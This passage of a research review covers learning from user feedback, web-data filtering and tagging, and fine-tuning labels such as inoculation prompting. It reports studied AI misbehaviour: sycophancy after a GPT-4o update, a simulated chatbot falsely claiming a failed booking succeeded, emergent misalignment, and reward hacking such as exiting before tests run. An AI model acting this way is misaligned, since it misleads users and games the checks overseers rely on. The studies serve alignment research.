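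Across posts of all kinds, people still slightly preferred the ones the ranking selected, by 0.06 SD. Engagement seems to have been in general a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics.

Milli and colleagues then kept the ten posts that each person had rated highest, out of about 20. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Political posts attacking the reader's opponents remained about as common. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile posts sharply reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

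The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and rating 20 posts in a survey differs from scrolling through a feed. A larger pool might also have included polite posts from political opponents that people would have been glad to see.

### What people type next

Chatbot users rarely rate answers, but they often react to them in other ways. In 40,000 chat sessions, *UXBench* (2026) counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 65 clicks on the dislike button. Someone who rephrases a request is trying to get a better answer, and a learner that treats this as dissatisfaction with the last answer will often be right. But the user may also have changed her mind, noticed a mistake in her own question, or wanted a second poem to compare with the first.

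An abandoned request is harder to interpret, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the similar point that a satisfied user may have no reason to copy an answer.

Early results on feedback in conversations were promising. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats and found that models could benefit from training on them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got more mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used chats from WildChat, where people got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where people came mainly to test and compare chatbots.

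The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. They counted praise, rephrasing, complaints, corrections and requests for missing information as feedback. By this broad definition, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback, and nearly all messages from the fifth onward did. Very little of the feedback was praise. The LMSYS figure probably overstates the rate for chats in general, because those conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples.

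GPT-4o-mini detected the feedback much less reliably. When it labelled whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it flagged only 36% of all messages with feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to good behavior, since it can be either sincere thanks or an attempt to manipulate the chatbot. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were worse than average, and many were "jailbreaks", attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Users praised the chatbot for complying to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best of all, perhaps because people were pleased with good answers to hard questions.

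### Whether training on reactions helps

Liu and colleagues next trained two small models in several ways. One method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. The others trained the models on new answers that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote with or without seeing the user's complaint. The table shows the results with WildChat data on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests.

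| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticized ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
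| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps when a request is vague but gets in the way when it is clear. Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, since new answers to random requests also raised every score.

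A scoring model also judged GPT-4o-mini's new answers to LMSYS requests. It preferred the version written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, and 48% when it was given the complaint too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame automatic judges for results like these. They made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, and asked models to repair all 2,000. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. A small model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%.

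The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real pieces of feedback. In cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred the large model's fixed answer just 34% of the time. This is good evidence that judges can miss real improvements, but the measure of success on real chats agreed only weakly with human judgments (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experiment also tested how well models repair an answer, not what they learn from training on the feedback.

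In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) try to learn only what a user's reaction supports. They have a model calculate the probability of each word in an answer twice, first from the request alone and then with the user's next message included. Training makes a word more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, so the model learns to leave them out. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

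Buening and colleagues' method raised the model Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following instructions from 83.9 to 85.0 when it used 14,000 conversations that others had selected for containing feedback. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, that score rose to 84.5, but a score for mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model toward harm.

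Even honest feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad for everyone. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a model to split each user reaction into parts. In real chats, about 19% of the parts were corrections that any good answer to the request would need, 43% were optional refinements, and 38% gave no reliable guidance. Their system makes the corrections part of its normal behavior and learns separately when a refinement is appropriate. When they trained it to treat both kinds as corrections, its score for following instructions fell from 69.7 to 67.6.

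### Hearts and thumbs

A rating button lets people address the system directly, but few use it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that software developers rated only about 0.6% of an assistant's answers. People who do click may not be judging the answer's quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people using Meta's chatbot often gave heart reactions to end a conversation warmly.

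The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward for the chatbot. They tested the results on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to someone who hadn't finished talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A learner that treats a heart as approval of the answer will miss that the person was often just being friendly as they left.

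*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a related problem with thumbs-up ratings. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained to predict these ratings favored long answers over useful questions. The developers stopped using its predictions as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

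### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave user ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

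The GPT-4o case shows how a company can miss the problem. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of their reaction. But it had judged that reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward. A bias in how people click would have affected the training and the test in the same direction. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

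Experiments since then confirm that people tend to like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a flattering model more even though it could make their judgment worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of people chose a flattering AI over a neutral one and a challenging one. People who had used a flattering AI were also less satisfied with their real social contacts. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated their satisfaction with an AI made more objective at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

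Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 1% of sound answers and 2% of poor but flattering ones. A thumbs-up then doubles the odds that the answer was poor, so a learner given these rates should count it against the answer. The lack of a thumbs-up is almost no evidence either way, because 99% of sound answers and 98% of poor ones don't get a thumbs-up.

People can also rate only what they see. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Its simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned in training to claim that the booking had worked. In another simulation, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from what it knew about them and behaved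 well with almost everyone else, so an average rating would hide the harm. Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed their weaknesses, but real people also often give ratings before they know how things turned out.

### Paid comparisons

A paid rater's behavior is the most clearly instructive, because she compares two answers so that a model will learn from her choice. The record also includes both options, which the noisily rational model needs to interpret that choice. By contrast, a thumbs-up doesn't record what the user would have accepted instead.

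A rater is trying to apply a company's guidelines and finish her work, and she usually has no use for the answer. If she is in a hurry, she may judge a program by how it looks, whereas the person who asked for it will find out whether it runs. A learner that treats her choices as users' preferences will also learn the company's priorities and her mistakes. Han and colleagues mention the problem of company priorities when explaining why they used hearts instead. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

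### How far to trust deliberate feedback

The best reason to trust deliberate feedback is that people direct it at the system. A user who writes "I said yes or no only" tells the system what went wrong and how to fix it, which it could hardly infer from her reading time. Twitter users likewise reported in surveys a dissatisfaction with political posts that was not apparent from their viewing time.

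People who give feedback to influence a system also have a reason to distort that feedback. Someone attempting a jailbreak praises the chatbot to change what it does next, so the learner can't assume that the two share a goal, an assumption that Milli and Dragan's ranking of literal and pedagogic robots requires. People may also give answers that flatter themselves. Someone who says in a survey that she wants fewer angry posts may mean it, or she may be describing the reader she would like to be.

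Behavior that people don't intend as feedback is harder to fake, because faking it usually takes time or effort. The coding company Cursor trains its model on how programmers use it. It reports that the model's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often after an update and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. A programmer has a practical reason to keep code that works, whether or not she likes the assistant's tone, but she may also keep bad code because she never checked it. Choices made out of habit, on impulse, as a test, or while people are still finding out what they like can look the same as choices that reflect settled preferences. And once people realize that a feed responds to how long they look at each item, they may scroll quickly past things they want to read.

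One way to use both kinds of evidence is to ask a few people what they wanted and learn which behavior predicts their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a system on questionnaires and finds that the answers correlate strongly with what people do afterwards. But answers are extremely scarce, and the people who give them may not be the ones who watch compulsively.

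## Filtering and tagging web text

A click log records which service a person was using and what they did next. People write web pages to teach, sell, argue, amuse or tell stories, but the pages usually reach a language model as bare text. Books have mixed purposes too. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

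A developer who wants a model to treat these kinds of text differently can remove some of it, give some of it more or less weight, or tag it and let the model learn what each tag means. Suppose ten pages name the town with the most roundabouts. Six copy the April Fools' story about Cwmbran, and four are reference pages that name another town.

- A model that reproduces the frequencies in all ten pages names Cwmbran 60% of the time.
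- If the developer counts each prank page as a quarter of a page, that falls to 27%.
- If the developer removes the prank pages, it falls to zero, but the model also loses six examples of what a prank looks like.
- If the developer tags each page as a prank or as reference, the model can learn to name Cwmbran after the first tag and the other town after the second.

Only tagging lets the model interpret a text differently according to its kind. But the benefit is less certain when nobody supplies a tag while using the model. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes what happens then:

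P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

The sum runs over the possible sources. The model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit could push it into "Reddit mode". Anyone who writes part of the prompt can influence that inference. *Steerable by Design* therefore supplies the tags through a separate channel that prompt text can't overwrite.

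### What an educational filter selects

Developers often decide what to remove by scoring the quality of each page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how its researchers built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text:

1. A language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, read 460,000 randomly chosen web pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The researchers trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, using 410,000 of the pages for training and 50,000 for testing.
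3. The smaller model scored the whole of FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens.
4. The researchers kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3. These contained 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the total.

Under the scoring prompt, a page earns one point for some basic information on educational topics and a second for addressing elements of education, even in a disorganized way. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from the school curriculum. The fourth is for pages that resemble a textbook chapter or tutorial, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material. The researchers told Llama to think of school pupils to keep it from favoring highly technical pages.

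The filter worked well for its intended use. Among models trained on 350 billion tokens, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the one trained on ordinary FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%, respectively.

However, the filter selects text that explains things, whether or not it reflects good values. The prompt includes no questions about why the author wrote the page, whether its claims are true or whether its advice is kind. A clear history of a dictator's rise could score well whether the author condemns him or admires him. A forum thread in which neighbors argue about sharing a driveway would probably score badly, though it may reveal more about what people consider fair.

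The filtered collection, FineWeb-Edu, has more pages on education and history than FineWeb, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on it also predicts casual writing less well. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia articles about mathematics and logic, but rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts and roughly doubled on tweets. Much of the incidental evidence about what people enjoy, resent or put up with is in the kinds of text that the filter tends to remove.

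### Tagging text with its source

Tagging keeps casual writing in the training data, and most web pages already have an address that could serve as a tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's address before each document for the first 90% of training. The model could read the address but didn't have to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

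A model with 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, matched an ordinary model after 160 billion tokens instead of 240 billion, a saving of a third. Gao and colleagues then tried other tags with the same amount of text:

| Tag before each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website's address | 56.7 |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2 |
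| A random string for each website | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Random strings worked as well as real addresses, so the gain seems to come largely from grouping related documents. A tag doesn't need to identify a page as coming from Wikipedia if the model can learn what pages with that tag have in common. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups, or may better organize what it learns.

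Another advantage of readable addresses is that a user can put one in a prompt. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that the benefit depends on which tags are used and when they are left out. They trained models on text from FineWeb-Edu, mixing in untagged documents throughout. With full web addresses as tags, 60 billion tokens were enough to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Broad topics and coarse quality scores brought no gain, and adding a quality score to the address removed the benefit of the address. They also tried leaving out addresses only at the end of training,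 which gave no improvement over ordinary training.

The coarse quality score had only three possible values, because the educational filter had already removed every page below 3. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) made the score about ten times finer, which saved as much training as a web address did. Detailed topics also helped, and a model trained with them needed 80 billion tokens to match ordinary training. Combining an address with a fine quality score gave the model an early lead that later disappeared. In another version, the topic came after the document, so the model had to predict it from the text. That also saved about 20 billion tokens, which suggests that models can benefit from learning to recognize what kind of text they have just read.

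Developers have begun to use such tags in released models. The training text for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) had tags for content type, language, domain and source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information in news text, where the right answer to a question can depend on the country. These tags record what a text is and where it came from, but not why somebody wrote it.

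### Jokes on serious websites

A source tag can separate jokes from facts when they appear on different websites. Gao and colleagues give the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who appears in biographies but also in memes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". If most of the memes come from one group of sites and most of the biographies from another, the addresses help the model tell them apart. But the larger news site that copied the Cwmbran story published it under the same address as its ordinary reports, so a source tag would have marked the prank as news.

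A developer needs a detector to tag individual jokes, and its flags are more reliable where jokes are more common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of jokes and wrongly flags 5% of serious pages. If 20% of the posts on a forum are jokes, 82% of the flagged posts are jokes. If only 1% of the pages on a news site are jokes, only 15% of the flagged pages are jokes. Removing every flagged page from the news site would discard more than five serious pages for each joke. Tagging them all as jokes would be little better, because the model would learn that text tagged as a joke is usually true. The detector would be more accurate if it also took the source into account.

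In 2024, Google's search tool advised putting glue on pizza after it retrieved a sarcastic forum post to answer a question. Removing the post from the model's training data would not have prevented this, because the tool would still have retrieved the post and needed to recognize the joke. A source tag on the search result might have helped, but only if the model had learned how often people on that forum are joking.

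### How tags can weaken a model's own judgment

A model trained with tags may become worse at working without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial languages, so that they knew exactly how each text was generated. Each string of symbols followed one of 32 possible grammars, determined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. During training, half of the strings had tags revealing some or all of these choices, and the other half had no tags.

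The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string without any tags and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically:

| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without tags | Tags for three choices | Tags for all five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When prompts contained only five symbols, the models trained with three or five tags nearly always failed. Tests of their internal states showed that they identified the grammar at about chance level. The tags had apparently made it less necessary for them to learn to recognize a grammar from a short sample. With longer prompts, they caught up with the model trained without tags, and the model trained with three tags did slightly better than it.

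Results with real web text fit this pattern. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, tagging documents with their web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were almost the same, at 46.7 and 46.9.

The same thing might happen with labels for purpose. A model that had always seen "this is a joke" before jokes might become slower to recognize an unlabelled one. Leaving out some of the labels might not prevent this, since half of the artificial strings had no tags. But real jokes contain many more clues than five symbols do, so the damage could be much smaller.

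### Learning which sources to rely on

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from new text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on facts about famous people, replacing their names with random aliases. Separate "definitions" linked aliases to people. For example, a definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, while a question elsewhere about what xyz did would have the answer "queen".

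Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second always contradicted them. In the next stage, the model saw new definitions, some with each string, but no questions or answers about them.

When the researchers tested the model on the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable string. The new definitions were all correct, so the difference came from what the model had learned about the strings. It had learned to reproduce definitions with either string equally well, but it relied more on those with the reliable string when answering questions. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

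The model needs to have some answers already to check a source against, as a child does when judging an informant. The reliable string gained influence because it agreed with other text in the training data, so a group of websites that repeated one another's falsehoods might gain influence the same way. Checking sources is even harder for values, because there may be no agreed answer.

The model didn't fully learn to disregard the unreliable string either. False definitions slightly lowered its accuracy in the first stage, which suggests that it partly treated them as true. In one test, where the model had to give the person's name directly, it did better with a new string than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result.

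### Marking text that a model should not imitate

Developers can also tag text by how much they would like a model to write that way. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this early on, with small models of 124 million parameters. For one task, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. The researchers compared several ways of using its scores:

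- **Removing:** leave out documents with a poor average score.
- **Weighting:** multiply each sentence's influence on training by exp(score / β), where the score is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. At β = 1, a sentence with a 90% probability counts 45% as much as one with a 10% probability.
- **Tagging:** put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence, then start with the "good" marker when using the model.

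Tagging gave the best balance between avoiding toxic text and keeping the model's general ability. The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tagging. A model can learn grammar and facts from a sentence marked "bad" while learning to produce such sentences only after that marker. When the task was to follow a Python style guide, removing poor examples reduced violations more than tagging did.

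The same classifier assigned the markers and evaluated the results, so any errors it made would have affected both. It also scored one sentence at a time, and its scores didn't reflect why someone had written the sentence. An insult would get much the same score whether a bully wrote it or a victim quoted it in a complaint.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering and tagging with rewriting, which can give a text a new purpose. In one example, a web page that displays a souvenir postcard of a lynching with hardly any comment becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why people did such things. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into conversations where an assistant refuses a request, and then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons.

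The study fine-tuned models with 1.7 billion parameters on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. It then tested how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of less safe pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
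| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | 8.4% |

Removing every unsafe page made the model slightly less safe, probably because its training data then contained none of the kinds of request it needed to refuse. Explaining harmful material worked better than removing it. But each step added new text as well as a new purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

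The researchers scattered the warning tag, a special marker, through harmful passages, at 5% of positions. They can also use the tag to steer the model's writing, by discarding continuations that seem likely to lead to it. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they used it from pretraining onward. The tag marks content as harmful but doesn't distinguish a criminal's instructions from a crime novel.

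### What text about AI teaches a model

Web text also contains stories, warnings and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Many of the writers wanted to prevent such behavior, but a model might learn from their text that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI.

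The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant in a difficult situation. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. For some models, the researchers had included artificial documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. They wrote these documents to match the questions drawn from articles, and wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

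| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the researchers trained all four models as chat assistants in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

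Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices, so that text does seem to affect behavior. But the filter removed technical discussion and warnings along with science-fiction villains, so the result doesn't show which of these had raised the rate. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The good examples often described an AI that considered the harmful action and explained why it chose the alternative, much as the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining* explained what was wrong with harmful material.

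The effect of bad examples was less consistent. They didn't change results on the textbook questions, and after further training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier to correct later. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the harmful action 42% of the time after further training.

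The researchers also tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. These helped much less than documents that closely matched the test. But much of their text was plot and scenery, and they rarely involved stakes as high as those in the test, so the result does not show whether models learn less from fiction.

The good examples may have worked so well partly because they resembled the questions. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Their added documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example leads to bad behavior more broadly.

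*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines the related practice of adding text about good AI behavior late in pretraining, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. It concludes that public evidence is not yet enough to show that this practice can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI. In one set of tests, the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules but demonstrated only some of them. The model reliably learned a rule only if it had seen that rule demonstrated, either in the added text or in later training.

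## Stating the purpose of behavior in fine-tuning data

Developers can test the effect of purpose more cleanly by fine-tuning on a small chosen set of examples than by rewriting web text, because they can keep the model's answers identical and change only the user's stated reason for asking.

Jan Betley and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with computer code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sets of examples. In the "insecure" set, a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. In the "educational" set, the assistant gives the same insecure code, but the user has requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. In the "secure" set, the assistant writes safe code.

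Models trained on the insecure set misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and in 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48 questions. Models trained on the educational or secure sets showed no such change on the same tests.

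Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code. As a hypothetical example, suppose a well-meaning assistant leaves a security hole in its code 2% of the time when nobody asks for one, and a malicious assistant does so 60% of the time. Seeing one unrequested hole would then raise the probability that the assistant is malicious from 1% to 23%. If a teacher asks for insecure code, the well-meaning assistant might supply it 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%, so seeing the same code would leave the probability at about 1%.

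### Asking for the unwanted behavior

The educational examples suggest a way to train on flawed data without learning all its flaws. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the idea into a general method:

1. Decide which behavior in the training data the model should not pick up.
2. Write a short instruction that asks for that behavior or describes it. This is the inoculation prompt.
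3. Put the instruction before the training examples, usually in the system prompt, where developers tell a chatbot how to behave. Leave the answers unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 models trained on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

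They then tried a mixture of half Spanish and half French answers. Without any instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half carried an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding a sentence to the training data that told the assistant it was malicious and evil greatly lowered the rate of misalignment in models trained to write insecure code or to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. It also helped models trained on harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, which had still caused some misalignment. The models kept the narrow habits that their examples taught, including writing insecure code, even without the instruction.

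For insecure code, an instruction prevented misalignment if it called the assistant malicious or mentioned that its code often contained subtle errors. A meaningless string of characters did not prevent it, and neither did a placebo instruction that said the assistant wrote code in much the same style but left out the errors. At least in this setting, the instruction therefore has to describe the behavior that the developers are worried about.

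Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) separately developed the same method in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their datasets contained programs written to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. Another contained mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn to agree with the user instead of solving them. In four such settings, asking for the bad habit during training reduced it afterwards, and the models still learned most of the useful skill. Irrelevant instructions had a much smaller effect.

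Developers must know in advance which habit to ask for. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

### Less to learn, or less to infer

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model more when the model gave the training answer a low probability. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 0.1% of the time on its own, but 90% when told to. If we treat the language as a single choice, the training penalty, −log P, is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model has almost nothing left to learn about speaking Spanish. It still gives the capital letters a low probability, so it learns those.

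*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses a similar idea for training that rewards some answers over others:

signal left to learn = original signal − β × [log P(answer | with label) − log P(answer | without label)]

Here β sets the scale of the reward. The difference in brackets is the part of the behavior that the label already accounts for. A label that doesn't make the answer more likely leaves the signal unchanged, which would explain why the placebo failed.

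Wichers and colleagues found evidence for this account. Instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training tended to better protect the model from learning it. The relationship was noisy, and some instructions protected a model that had never been trained to follow instructions, even though they did not make it cheat before training.

Tan and colleagues also created an expectation from scratch by training a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Beginning these examples with "You are Bob" limited how much Spanish the model learned, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. This suggests that a label can work by using an association the model has only recently learned, though not reliably.

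Another explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would give such answers. An assistant that cheats unprompted may seem subversive or malicious, and training then makes the model more likely to play a malicious assistant everywhere. If the user asked for the cheating, it doesn't imply malice. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the difference to that between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

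These explanations are compatible because they mostly answer different questions. Surprise explains how a label can stop a model from learning Spanish, which reveals nothing about anyone's intentions. Inferred character explains why learning to write insecure code would affect a model's advice about marriage or medicine. Tan and colleagues use both, suggesting that a label describing the assistant as malicious "explains away" the malice that the model would otherwise infer from the examples. The label only has to account for the behavior, and doesn't need to give a kind reason for it, such as a teacher's request.

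Some evidence for the role of character comes from models' internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies patterns of this activity that correspond to a "misaligned persona", including a toxic one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a related structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the examples, so it may have prevented more than a change of character.

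Nadaf also compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code requested for education. For 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, the insecure version pushed the model further toward misaligned answers than the educational version did. The difference was only about 7% of the push both versions shared. Ordinary chat data pushed the model harder in that direction than insecure code did.

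After 375 training steps, stating the purpose had not visibly reduced misaligned behavior. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Emergent misalignment from code was weak in this small model, so the result doesn't refute the original comparison. But it shows that a model can register the purpose of an answer at the start of training without behaving better at the end.

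### Cheating during reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, which Tan and Wichers used, a model learns to reproduce existing answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A coding model can earn a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In reinforcement learning, the label goes before the task, and the model then produces the cheating itself.

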